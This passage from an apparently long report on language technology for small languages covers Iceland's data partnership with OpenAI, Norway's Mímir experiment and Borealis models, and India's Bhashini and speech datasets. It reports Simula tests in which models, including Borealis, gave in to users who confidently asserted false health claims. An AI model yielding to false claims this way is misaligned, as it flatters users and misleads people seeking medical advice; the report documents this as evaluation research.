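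The current programme is small. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) proposes at least 100 million krónur a year for core projects, 60 million for grants to put the technology to use and 40 million for maintenance. At 150 krónur to the euro, the total of 200 million is about €1.3 million a year. Lithuania's spending of almost €10 million is more than seven times as high, but its population is also about seven times as large, so both countries spend roughly the same per head, a little over €3.

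### The arrangement with OpenAI

In May 2022 Iceland's president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, and its culture minister led a delegation to large technology companies in the United States. They showed what the programme had built and offered to help add Icelandic to the companies' products. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and the Icelandic software company Miðeind, according to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), which the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote with Almannarómur and Miðeind. The two companies announced the collaboration in 2023, when GPT-4 came out.

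Miðeind had already fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the ability to write correct Icelandic "just wasn't there", said Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, Miðeind's chief executive at the time. GPT-4 was much better even before Miðeind worked on it, though it still made grammatical mistakes, wrote sentences that read like translations and got facts about Icelandic culture wrong. Þorsteinsson put together a team of 40 volunteers to correct it.

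OpenAI writes that this kind of human feedback gets results with just 100 examples, compared with the 300,000 used on GPT-3. The comparison is misleading because the model changed along with the method. An Icelandic adjective has to agree with its noun across three genders, four cases and two numbers, which makes 24 combinations, and no set of 100 examples could teach that system to a model that hadn't already learned most of it. More likely, GPT-4 had learned a good deal of Icelandic from its original training text, much more than GPT-3 had, and the feedback made it apply what it had learned more consistently.

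### How a volunteer's correction changes a model

A volunteer gave GPT-4 a request, and the model produced four answers. The volunteer chose the best and edited it into an ideal answer. OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4 further. It has published little about this training for Icelandic, but the standard method works as follows.

The edited answer serves as an example to imitate, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The choice among the four answers trains a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person will choose answer *i* is

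P(i) = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)].

If the reward model scores the four answers 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts that a volunteer will choose the first 61% of the time, the second 22% and each of the others 8%. If the volunteer picks the second, perhaps because the first has a wrong ending, training raises the second answer's score and lowers the rest. The first answer's score falls furthest because the model had given it the highest probability. After many such choices, the model can score answers that no volunteer has seen.

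The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually maximise

average score − β × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's current probabilities and those it started with. AI Singapore used the same measure to pull a student model towards its teacher. Here it holds the model close to its earlier self, and β sets how firmly. Without it, the model could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well, because the reward model is only an approximation of what the volunteers want.

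OpenAI published one answer that GPT-4 gave after the first round of feedback, along with a correction. The question was whether Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in prams, and GPT-4 correctly answered that they do. But it wrote "fresh clean wind" as *fersk hrein vindur*, with feminine endings on the adjectives, although *vindur* is masculine. The correction changes this to *ferskur hreinn vindur* and restores a missing accent elsewhere, but it leaves in *nægur klætt* (roughly "enough dressed"), which has an adjective where Icelandic needs an adverb. One missed error is little evidence about the volunteers' work as a whole, but a model trained on such corrections is trained to treat any missed errors as part of the ideal answer.

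### What Iceland gave and what it received

After an initial feedback stage, Iceland had by September 2024 made more than 4 billion words of Icelandic text available to OpenAI, along with benchmarks for measuring progress. The ministry reports that OpenAI used the text in GPT-4 Turbo and in every later model up to that time. If Icelandic takes about two tokens per word, 4 billion words come to 8 billion tokens. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its training sets, but 8 billion tokens would be about 0.02% of the data used to train Alibaba's Qwen 3, and a little less than GoTo gathered for four regional languages of Indonesia.

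Literary text was hard to obtain because authors and publishers worried that free copies would reduce sales and that models would imitate their style. Norway drew on its national library's collections, but the Icelandic programme negotiated with the Writers' Union of Iceland. Under their compromise, authors contribute manuscripts, and the programme cuts them into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles the fragments and by default leaves out the authors' names.

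This makes it very hard to rebuild a whole book from the data. The protection for style is weaker than the ministry suggests, since a model may also have been trained on a well-known author's work from the web, with the name attached. The deal also limits training, because a model can learn vocabulary and sentence structure from 500-word passages but not how a plot develops over several chapters.

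Miðeind's tests showed OpenAI that its models handled rare letters poorly and split Icelandic into too many tokens. According to the ministry, the exchanges that followed helped improve support for many languages, especially in GPT-4o, whose tokenizer has a larger and more multilingual vocabulary.

*The Icelandic Approach* mentions no payment in either direction and gives no contract terms. It describes Iceland's return as better Icelandic in products that Icelanders already use. Miðeind also had a commercial interest, because it planned to run its voice assistant, Embla, on GPT-4. OpenAI got a test case for improving its models in smaller languages. Unlike AI Singapore, Iceland did not get a model it could keep. OpenAI decides how much weight the Icelandic text gets in training, and can change or withdraw a model that Icelandic companies have built on.

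Based on its experience, the ministry advises speakers of other small languages to clean their own web text instead of relying on a developer's general filters, since someone who knows the language is better at spotting rubbish. It wants developers to check that a model which refuses to explain bomb-making in English also refuses in smaller languages. It also argues that companies alone should not decide what counts as toxic or biased speech. Iceland was preparing a public campaign in which people would judge Icelandic comments for this purpose.

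The ministry accepts that leading models may never support every language adequately, and its advice depends on each community first assessing its money, people and text realistically. Icelandic has a standard written form, a rich country behind it and a decade of public investment, and few languages of its size have all three.

### Miðeind's benchmarks

Miðeind runs a public leaderboard that ranks general models on Icelandic tasks. Some Icelandic tests are translated from English, which makes them cheap to produce and allows comparison between languages.

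Other tests need rewriting. WinoGrande, an English test, is based on puzzles such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. In Icelandic, the pronoun's gender would reveal the answer, because the word for a trophy (*bikar*) is masculine and a common word for a suitcase (*taska*) is feminine. Someone has to find nouns of the same gender or write a new sentence.

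Miðeind also used Wikipedia to write a set of questions on Icelandic history and culture. A model's answers to such questions can depend on the language they are asked in. When asked in Icelandic how many people sit in parliament, GPT-4 gave the figure for Iceland, 63. When asked in English, it responded with a request to specify the country and a list of several others.

The ministry wrote in 2024 that the benchmarks had "confirmed gradual improvement with each update of the GPT models", but it published no scores. OpenAI had led the leaderboard, but in November 2025 Miðeind announced that Google's Gemini 3 had taken first place.

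### How much of the progress is due to Iceland's data

Models clearly write better Icelandic than they did in 2022. To find out how much the Icelandic data contributed, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical versions of a model, one with the data and one without, and test both. The ministry reports no such comparison, and Iceland can't run one because it has neither the models nor the rest of the training data. The published accounts also come from the partners, and OpenAI's is a customer story that ends with an invitation to learn more about ChatGPT for business.

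Much of the improvement would have happened anyway. GPT-4 was already much better at Icelandic than GPT-3.5 when the volunteers started. The new tokenizer also helped other languages, such as Hindi. Miðeind's complaints may have encouraged OpenAI to make that change, but OpenAI had other reasons to make it because it had a large market in India.

A rough estimate is possible from outside. It would compare Icelandic with a language that started at a similar level but had no such programme:

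estimated effect = (gain in Icelandic) − (gain in the comparison language).

If a model's test score rose from 60 to 80 in Icelandic and from 60 to 75 in the other language, Iceland's data could account for at most about 5 of the 20 points, provided nothing else affected the two languages differently.

That last condition is hard to meet. Faroese is the closest relative of Icelandic, but a model that learns Icelandic probably gets better at Faroese too, which would make Iceland's contribution look smaller than it was. OpenAI also used Icelandic to test methods for other small languages. If the methods worked, they would have improved performance in the comparison language as well, and the estimate would leave out the benefit to other languages, which would be the most valuable result of the arrangement.

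Comparing companies doesn't settle the matter either. Google overtook OpenAI in Icelandic without, as far as is publicly known, a similar partnership, which suggests that working closely with Miðeind was not decisive. But the programme's text collections are open to every developer, so Google could have trained on much of the same text, and no major model is certain to have been trained without it.

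Iceland gave OpenAI the benchmarks along with the text, which carries the same risk as AI Singapore's use of its own benchmark. Miðeind could reduce this risk by keeping some questions private and writing new ones for each generation of models.

The data very likely helped somewhat. Four billion words of clean text is a lot for a language this size, and the ministry notes that web text in small languages tends to be poor. But no published evidence shows how much of the improvement came from the data.

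### The dispute over a state model

In 2023 the government's working group on language technology already disagreed about whether Iceland should build its own systems. According to the programme for 2024–2026, some members doubted that it needed to build them from scratch when adapting foreign technology could work better and cost less. The group also worried that fully funded public projects would compete with Icelandic companies. In July 2025 the government published an action plan, *Aðgerðaáætlun um gervigreind 2025-2027*, which provides for a national centre for AI and language technology and emphasises the use of Icelandic data in language models.

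In a June 2026 opinion article on the news site Vísir, *Opinber gögn eru þjóðarauðlind*, Arnþórsson (2026) called public data a national resource and wrote that the state must create its own language model. A month later Vísir published Hafsteinn Einarsson's *Við þurfum ekki að kaupa gervigreindarfullveldið að utan* ("We do not need to buy AI sovereignty from abroad"). The two positions are compatible, since making a model in Iceland is one way to avoid buying sovereignty from abroad. The disagreement in Iceland is about how much the state should build and how much it should leave to companies, Icelandic or foreign.

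The main argument for a state model is control. Important services increasingly run on foreign systems that process Icelandic data outside the country's jurisdiction, and the most sensitive of these data are health records and administrative files. With its own model, the government could keep such data on its own computers and decide when to replace the model. If public data are as valuable as a natural resource, it is also fair to ask why Iceland should give them to some of the world's richest companies for free.

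Supporters of the existing policy can answer that, in return for the data, the companies give everyone AI that works better in Icelandic. A state model would not put Icelandic into the phones, games and office software that people use, which was the reason for going to OpenAI. Charging for the data might lead developers to leave it out, since so few customers would notice. The state would also have to keep paying to update its own model, because one that is competitive this year will be well behind in two years.

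Cost is a weaker objection if the state starts from an open-weight model. Iceland's 8 billion tokens are far too few to train a good general model from scratch, but one pass of further training on them would take about 195 chip-hours and cost roughly $600, based on the training speed and assumed hourly chip price for AI Singapore's 30-billion-parameter model. Adding English and code in the proportions that AI Singapore used for SEA-LION version 3 would bring the total to about $1,100. Salaries, testing and the computers to serve the model to the public would cost vastly more. It is less clear whether users would gain anything, because SEA-LION barely improved on base models that were already good in a language. A somewhat weaker model that runs inside Iceland could still be the better choice for sensitive records.

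In October 2026 a government-appointed expert group published 69 proposals on AI. Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Makes 69 Recommendations* (2026) says the subjects include schools, language technology, data, copyright and public-sector AI, and All Things Nordic's *Iceland’s AI Plan Puts Language and Public Services at the Centre* (2026) describes the aim as adopting AI on the country's own terms. The proposals on data and copyright matter whether Iceland develops a state model or works with a foreign one, because either would need the same Icelandic texts.

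In November 2025 Iceland's education ministry and Anthropic, another foreign company, announced a national pilot that gives teachers access to Anthropic's model, Claude, for tasks such as preparing lessons. Mistakes in Claude's Icelandic could end up in teaching materials, so an evaluation of the pilot should count language errors as well as the hours teachers save.

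## Norway: an experiment on what books and newspapers add

In 2024 Norwegian researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers. Nobody has published such a comparison for Iceland. The National Library of Norway led the project, called Mímir, with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The government wanted evidence on which to base a payment scheme for authors.

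### Texts the library held but could not freely use

Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit copies of what they publish with the National Library. Many countries have such a rule, known as legal deposit, to preserve a record of their culture. In Norway, it also gave the library an unusually complete collection of text for training a model. But owning a copy doesn't give the library the right to train on it. According to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, training on recent literature and newspapers would in most cases infringe the rights of authors, publishers or media companies.

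In November 2023 rights holders demanded that the government compensate them for the use of their work in generative AI. Their complaint was mainly about foreign companies. Kopinor manages copyright collectively for Norwegian authors and publishers. Its *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the contract that later settled the matter for newspapers, describes the global companies' AI as "largely based on unlawful use of copyrighted works". According to NTNU's *The project “MIMIR” on copyrighted content*, the culture ministry asked the library on 8 December to investigate and to deliver a final report by 1 July 2024. The researchers had six months to gather the text, train the models and write most of the tests.

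### How the researchers isolated the effect

The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes two collections of text. The "base" collection held 40.1 billion words from sources such as web crawls and Wikipedia, without the restricted books and newspapers. The "extended" collection added those, for a total of 82.1 billion words.

The researchers trained two models on each collection, one from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B, a mostly English open-weight model from 2023. All four had 7 billion parameters and the same architecture and settings, and each processed about 160 billion words in training. To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the researchers trained the base model that had been built from scratch for another 10,000 steps, about 25 billion words, on each of nine selections, such as newspapers alone or fiction alone. Finally, they fine-tuned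 the four original models on 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers.

The 17 models took 270,000 chip-hours in total. That is about 20 times as many as AI Singapore needed for both sizes of SEA-LION 4.8, though the chips differed. The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks covering nine skills, including reading comprehension, translation, grammar and variety of vocabulary.

Models from different developers differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and fine-tuning as well as in their data, and any of these could explain a better score. The Mímir researchers held all of these factors constant except the data, so a difference between the base and extended models must come from the text or from chance.

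Some of the benefit may come from the variety of the added text rather than its quality. Each model was trained on 160 billion words, so the base models went through their collection four times and the extended models about twice. A cleaner test would have cut the extended collection to the size of the base one. "Copyrighted" is also a loose label for what the researchers left out, since most pages in a web crawl are under copyright too, so Mímir measured what restricted books and newspapers add to text from the open web.

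### Newspapers, non-fiction and fiction

The table shows how much each addition changed the average score of the base model trained from scratch. A gain of 6.37% would raise a score of 50 to about 53.

| Text added | Billions of words | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All restricted text, from the start of training | 42.0 | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
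| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |
| Non-fiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly all of the benefit. They helped about twice as much as non-fiction books, even though they contained fewer words. Adding the non-fiction to the newspapers gained another 0.15 points, too little to be meaningful. Newspapers may have had an advantage because several of the tests, such as summarising an article, resemble journalism.

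Training on fiction gave the model the most varied writing of any selection, but also the worst grammar and punctuation. The researchers call this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate whose novels can run on for pages without a full stop. These results do not show that novels are useless for training. The National Library of Norway acknowledges that it lacked good tests of creative writing and that its tests may favour commercially valuable tasks. The fiction collection was also so small that the model was trained on it more than five times over to fill the 10,000 steps, compared with about twice for the newspapers, and this repetition may have contributed to the poor results.

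The gains from the separate selections are probably due in part to longer training. Each of those models trained 16% longer than the base model, and none of the 17 models spent the extra steps on more of the unrestricted text, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer training helps by itself. Longer training can't explain the difference of almost 8 points between newspapers and fiction, because both models trained for the same number of steps.

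### Starting from an existing model

Among the models trained from scratch, the extended one ranked above the base one in all nine skills. For the pair that started from Mistral, the library's ranking table places the extended model higher in four skills, equal in two and lower in three. The accompanying text contradicts the table on which model was better at Norwegian grammar and at truthfulness. The library calls the difference between these two models "very small" and had not tested whether it was statistically significant.

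The models that started from Mistral were also the best overall, although starting from a mostly English model hurt performance on some tasks. Mistral had apparently already learned, from other text, most of what the restricted text taught a new model. Nobody outside the company knows what that other text was, and it may have included copyrighted works. Fine-tuning on instructions improved all four models by similar amounts, so it didn't make up for missing text.

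The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much two identical runs would differ by chance. The library also points out that the models were 25 times smaller than GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Larger models might learn more from the same books, or might need them less because they start with broader knowledge. The results with Mistral favour the second possibility, as does SEA-LION's experience that regional training adds little to a base model that is already good in a language.

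### What Norway pays for newspapers

The government then commissioned the library to develop models for Norwegian and the Sámi languages and provided money to compensate newspapers, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. Nasjonalbiblioteket's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) reports that the library spent 2025 recruiting staff and starting the work, and that it had orders to negotiate with rights holders.

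On 19 December 2025 the library and Kopinor signed an agreement worth 45 million kroner for 2026, rising each year with consumer prices. At 11.5 kroner to the euro, this is about €3.9 million, or three times what Iceland planned to spend each year on its whole language technology programme. The sum pays only for the right to use the text, not for staff or computers. The library had collected 3.5 billion words of newspaper text for its most recent model, so the 2026 price is about 13 kroner (€1.10) per thousand words. In November 2026 the publishers' association, Mediebedriftene, announced in *Nå skal språkmodell-millionene deles ut!* (2026) that the money was ready to pay out.

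The library may train on newspaper text once it is a year old. The agreement excludes magazines, the trade press and pictures. Publishers can withdraw their articles, but only from future training. Models the library has already released stay in use even if the agreement ends. The library can give its models away but cannot pass on the text. It may end or renegotiate the agreement if so many publishers withdraw that the remaining text is no longer representative.

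The National Library of Norway's licence (2026) prohibits users of the models from deliberately reconstructing the training text or offering a service whose main purpose is to replace access to the newspapers. Companies can otherwise use the models commercially. The restrictions have already affected research. *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) compares one of the library's models with its base model on figures from Norwegian law. It leaves the raw answers unpublished, partly because the licence also covers uses of a model's output.

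The agreement cites Mímir as proof of the "substantial value" of protected text. That is fair for the models trained from scratch, but the library now builds on Google's Gemma, and Mímir found little benefit when training started from an existing model. Better test scores are therefore a weak reason to pay for the text. A stronger reason is that the agreement lets the library legally publish models trained on recent Norwegian journalism, while newspapers get some income from them. Norway also gets a model it can keep, unlike Iceland.

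The legal basis is still incomplete because the agreement explicitly does not cover the text that the base model's developer used. Norway pays its own newspapers for their text but builds on a foreign model whose training data it cannot inspect. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about unlawful copying in the agreement's preamble, although training from scratch would cost far more and probably produce a worse model.

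Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026) reports that the parties have agreed on terms for books. The library's latest training data include only 371 million words of scanned library books, compared with 18.1 billion words of copyrighted books in Mímir. In Mímir, adding non-fiction to newspapers barely improved test scores. If that result holds for newer models, the small share of books lowers their scores only slightly.

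### The Borealis models

The first main release of Borealis, the library's new family of models, came in May 2026. It had five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Gemma 3. Each size comes in two versions (National Library of Norway, 2026). Only the full version was trained on about 10,000 newspaper examples of writing headlines and opening paragraphs. The training data is otherwise the same, so each pair is another controlled comparison. The full versions did slightly better on some measures, but this is weak evidence of the newspapers' overall value because the examples cover only one narrow task.

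In August the library launched models pretrained on newspapers too. It trains and tests Borealis on two publicly funded supercomputers, Olivia and LUMI, according to *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026) by Sigma2, which runs Norway's national computing services for research. A preview of Borealis 2 followed on 21 August. According to the model card, *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the library's AI lab (NbAiLab) further pretrained Google's Gemma 4 on 47.6 billion words, about 13% of them from newspapers, and then fine-tuned it. The lab warns in the card that the preview is not fully aligned for safety.

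In the library's own tests, the May models were strongest in Norwegian language and knowledge, while Gemma remained strong on several general measures. Simula, a research institute in Oslo, tested 21 models for its *State of AI in Norway* (2026). Simula's software simulates a user who makes a realistic request and then keeps insisting over several turns, and a second model scores the conversation for safety. The scenarios include child welfare and dealings with NAV, the welfare agency. Simula ran each test ten times per model.

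On health scenarios, Borealis scored up to 22.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the Gemma 3 models it came from. But the two largest Borealis models were 3.5 to 5.1 points worse at resisting a user who confidently asserted something false. Michael Riegler, who led the tests, suspects that the fine-tuning made them more fluent but also more accommodating. Giving in to false claims is a serious fault in a health adviser, though every model that Simula tested had it, including general models. In the hardest medical cases, 85% to 92% of responses to confident false claims were critical failures.

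The health result is good evidence that fine-tuning helped, but not that Borealis is better than the best current general model. The 22.8 figure is the largest improvement rather than the average, and Google has since replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4. Sigma2 accepts that Norwegian models cannot match the largest foreign ones in size, but argues that a model refined for one field can beat a much larger model in that field.

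For laws and health advice, Simula recommends retrieving the current rules from official sources instead of relying on what a model learned in training. The newspaper agreement makes this more important. The training text for the Borealis 2 preview stops at 1 January 2025, so the model was more than 19 months out of date when the library released it.

### Nynorsk and Sámi

Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and far more people write Bokmål. The Sámi languages, which indigenous people speak across northern Scandinavia, Finland and part of Russia, belong to a different language family, so Norwegian text helps a model less with them. To compensate for the shortage of text in the smaller languages, the library repeated the text it had. The figures below, in millions of words, come from the Borealis 2 preview.

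| Language | Collected | Of which newspapers | After repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bokmål | 24,311 | 3,223 | 24,311 |
| Nynorsk | 1,112 | 318 | 11,121 |
| Northern Sámi | 42 | 0.02 | 137 |
| Southern Sámi | 2.5 | 0.06 | 25 |
| Lule Sámi | 1.9 | 0.003 | 19 |

The newspaper agreement helps Nynorsk most. Newspapers supply 29% of the Nynorsk text, compared with 13% of the Bokmål, and repeating the Nynorsk text raises its share of the collection from 3% to 23%. For the three Sámi languages in the table, the newspapers contain only about 82,000 words, roughly the length of one novel. The agreement costs 45 million kroner a year but does almost nothing for these languages, so better Sámi models will depend on other sources of text.

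Repeating the same 1.9 million words ten times in training helps only to a limited extent, because it adds no new vocabulary or facts. The University of Oslo has put more emphasis on Sámi. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2025) continued training an existing model in three stages to produce NorMistral-11B for Bokmål, Nynorsk and Northern Sámi. The National Library of Norway concedes that NorMistral remains very strong on some Sámi and translation tasks. The university has since gained access to four large European supercomputers for further work on Norwegian and Sámi models, according to Sigma2's *Norwegian Language Technology Scales Up with Access to Europe’s Largest Supercomputers* (2025).

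Progress in Sámi is also hard to measure. The *NorEval dashboard*, a public comparison of models by the University of Oslo's LTG group, uses 35 tasks based on Norwegian sources, with parallel versions for Bokmål and Nynorsk. Only three tasks cover Northern Sámi: translation to and from Bokmål, and a grammar test. None cover Southern or Lule Sámi.

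## India: a public language platform and state-backed models

India's constitution recognises 22 official languages, and the 2011 census found 121 languages with more than 10,000 speakers each. Many Indian languages have almost no digital text, and some are rarely written at all. Indian researchers have therefore put much of their effort into recording speech, whereas Norway's could start from a national library's text.

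India's central government runs Bhashini, a platform that lets public services use translation and speech models. Its IndiaAI Mission gives Indian teams computing power to train their own large models.

### What a public service calls

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology steers Bhashini, which is run by a division of a corporation the ministry created, according to the consultancy Sattva (2023). The platform's repository holds models from the Indian Institutes of Technology and other institutions, and it may include several for the same task in the same language.

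Software reaches these models through "pipelines", which are fixed sequences of tasks. Bhashini's *Overall Understanding of the API Calls* describes three requests. The developer first searches for a pipeline that does, for example, speech recognition followed by translation. In the second request, the developer specifies the pipeline and the tasks wanted from it, and in the third, sends the recording or text and receives the result. Some pipelines are better suited to medicine and others to farming. Developers can build a prototype for free but need a paid version for a live service.

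If a Hindi speaker phones a service that works in Tamil, one model transcribes the Hindi and another translates it into Tamil. A model then translates the answer into Hindi, and a speech model reads it aloud. Each model works from the previous one's output, so mistakes carry forward. If the recogniser gets 14% of words wrong at random, it transcribes a ten-word question without error only 22% of the time (0.86 to the tenth power). Real errors cluster and many are harmless, so callers would do better, but a mistaken place name or amount can still spoil the exchange.

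The platform now offers more than 350 models, supports over 500 government websites and handles 15 million inferences a day, according to *Digital India BHASHINI Division enables availability of advanced AI models*, a promotional article. An inference is one run of a model, so a single spoken exchange probably counts several times. The platform covers 36 languages in text and 23 in speech. The article describes the system as independent of the large foreign cloud companies, though it runs partly on an NVIDIA cloud service. Microsoft says that at an earlier stage, with about 300 models, the platform ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

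### Recording people who describe pictures

Bhashini started with no data for many languages. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, told a conference on 3 December 2026 that people in the field described pictures aloud and then translated what they had said. A report by the news agency IANS, *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), adds that Bhashini later turned to voluntary contributions, collected through campaigns. State governments now run their own campaigns with Bhashini, some of them paid. Goa's government is collecting Konkani data in an effort launched by the state's chief minister.

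Nag ties data collection to services people can use, such as job searches in local languages. Once people see the benefit, Bhashini asks them for more data. Its agreements with other public bodies work similarly. IANS's *Govt to develop multilingual AI for citizen-centric governance, public service delivery* (2026) describes one with NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, that lets officials and citizens contribute text, audio and video through BhashaDaan, Bhashini's crowdsourcing site.

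The best-documented use of pictures is Project Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore and its technology park run with Google. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people, about 12 minutes each. The recordings cover 105 languages and 165 of India's roughly 800 districts.

Vaani's organisers chose places before languages. In each district, contractors photographed local scenes and recruited at least 800 residents aged 20 to 70, balanced by gender. Coordinators checked identity documents to confirm that speakers were local. Each speaker looked at a picture on a phone and said whatever came to mind, in the language they used at home. This works for people who cannot read and avoids the stiffness of a script read aloud.

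The contracts linked payment to quality. If less than 3% of the audio in a batch broke the rules, the university accepted and paid for all of it. If more than 10% did, the university rejected the whole batch. Between those limits, the contractor had to replace the faulty recordings. Transcribers came from the same district as the speakers. They transcribed only 2,043 hours, or 6.5% of the total, because transcription is expensive and models can also learn from untranscribed audio.

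The dataset's Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) lets anyone use the data, including commercially, if they give credit. The team removes names and other identifying details, and acknowledges that people could misuse the recordings to clone voices.

A study by Pulikodan and colleagues supports the decision to sample by district. They fine-tuned separate copies of a small speech model on Hindi from nine states, and each copy did better on Hindi from nearby states than from distant ones. A large amount of Hindi data from one region may therefore be of limited use in another. The picture method also has a drawback, because people describing a market stall in a quiet place do not use the words they would need to ask about a pension over a bad phone line.

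### AI4Bharat's datasets and models

AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras, has produced many of the open datasets and models for India's 22 official languages. Both the state and philanthropies fund it. *IndicMT Eval* (2022) thanks Bhashini for a grant that made IIT Madras its data management unit. It also thanks the foundations of Nandan Nilekani, a founder of the software company Infosys, and Rohini Nilekani, which paid for researchers, computing and managers for the data collection.

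The lab's IndicVoices collection holds about 23,700 hours of speech from 51,000 people in all 22 languages. The lab also built a translation model, *IndicTrans2* (2023), that covers all 22. When translating from English, it scored 1.7 points above the best commercial system of the time and 4.1 above the best open one. When translating into English, it was only about a point ahead of either. The developers credit the gains to human-translated text. The comparison is more than three years old, and general models have improved a great deal since.

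In September 2026 AI4Bharat, NVIDIA and Bodhan AI, a centre for education that grew out of IIT Madras, released open models for speech, translation and reading printed text. According to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026), educational applications that use them will stay free for learners, teachers and partner states. The speech recogniser, Bodhan AI's *Indic-Transcribe-core*, starts from an NVIDIA model and covers the 22 languages plus Indian English, Bhojpuri and Bhili.

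Its licence is stricter than Vaani's. Companies can run the model in their own products, but they generally need permission to sell access to it as a service. A company with more than 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue from its product needs a separate licence. A large foreign company therefore can't build the work into its products without permission, whereas Iceland's open licences would allow it to.

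### How often the speech models are wrong

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. A system that adds many words can score above 100.

The widest comparison comes from *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces IISc's own recogniser. The researchers trained it in three stages. First, it learned from untranscribed Vaani recordings with short stretches masked, picking the correct sound for each gap from 51 candidates. Next, also without transcripts, it learned to match recordings with the pictures that had prompted them. Finally, it trained on about 30,600 hours of transcribed speech from 24 public datasets. The paper reports no results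 for a version trained without the picture stage, so it is unclear how much that stage helped.

SraVaani supports 65 languages, including 44 that none of the other tested systems officially supports. The table gives word error rates for some of them. IndicConformer is an older AI4Bharat model, and Saaras v3 is a commercial one from Sarvam AI. Bhojpuri, Garo and Nyishi are not among the 22 official languages.

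| Language | Test speech | Gemini 3 Flash | Saaras v3 | IndicConformer | SraVaani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 52 hours | 14.5 | 14.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| Bengali | 32 hours | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| Maithili | 5.6 hours | 50.0 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 27.5 |
| Manipuri | 20 minutes | 103.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Konkani | 11 minutes | 80.9 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 54.7 |
| Santali | 7 minutes | 72.0 | 71.0 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
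| Bhojpuri | 2.1 hours | 45.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 | 34.8 |
| Garo | 1.1 hours | 69.4 | 106.2 | – | 9.5 |
| Nyishi | 8 minutes | 90.7 | 96.3 | – | 93.9 |

In Hindi, the four systems score within a point of each other. In Konkani and Santali, both official languages, even the best system gets more than half the words wrong, far too many for a telephone service. The test samples for these languages are tiny, but the results are so poor that larger samples would be unlikely to show acceptable accuracy. SraVaani had more than 100 hours of transcribed speech in each language, so Goa's campaign for Konkani may need to collect the right kind of speech as well as more of it.

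SraVaani had an advantage because its training data came from the same collections as the test data. An unusually close match between the training and test recordings seems a likelier explanation for its low error rate on Garo than the one the team gives, which is help from related, better-resourced languages. The team explains the high error rate on Nyishi by saying that Tibeto-Burman languages have no such relative in the training data, and Garo is also Tibeto-Burman.

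*Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate test of Hindi alone, with 5,050 recordings from 102 districts and three independent transcripts of each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error rate, at 19.0%, just ahead of Saaras v3 at 19.5% and IndicConformer at 20.0%. When the researchers accepted any word that matched one of the three transcripts, Gemini's rate fell to 12.3%, so about a third of its apparent errors were legitimate variants, such as different spellings.

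The systems differed more in how well they handled background noise. Between the quietest and noisiest recordings, the error rate rose by 3.7 percentage points for IndicConformer and 34.1 for Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser. Every system made more errors on English words inside Hindi sentences than on Hindi words. The gap was 2.6 points for Google's Chirp 3 and 15.6 for the open Hindi model Shrutam.

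Results on another test, Voice of India, favour Indian developers much more. Bodhan AI's Indic-Transcribe-core has an average error rate of 8.7% over 15 languages, compared with 10.7% for Saaras v3 and 21.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Even in Hindi, Gemini makes more than twice as many errors as Saaras. Bodhan AI reported these results itself, and the recordings and scoring differ from Vaani's. The test also leaves out nine of the 22 official languages, including Konkani, Manipuri and Santali, where a good result would be most informative.

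### Use in government

Bhashini's models are now used for work in which mistakes matter. In September 2026, the national auditor launched a service to translate its documents and audit reports, according to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026). NITI Aayog uses Bhashini to write and translate the minutes of meetings. IANS's *New govt initiative to boost multilingual access across public procurement ecosystem* (2026) reports that the government's online marketplace for public purchasing signed an agreement in June to add translation and voice assistants to reduce the language barrier for sellers.

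The official figures count models, websites and inferences, which indicate how much people use the system but not how well it works. Tests on public recordings are only a rough guide, because a caller's phone line and vocabulary may differ from those in the recordings. For the auditor, a better measure would be how many changes a translator has to make per page, with a separate count of errors in numbers. For a voice service, it would be how many callers get what they phoned for without human help.

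### How the IndiaAI Mission supports national models

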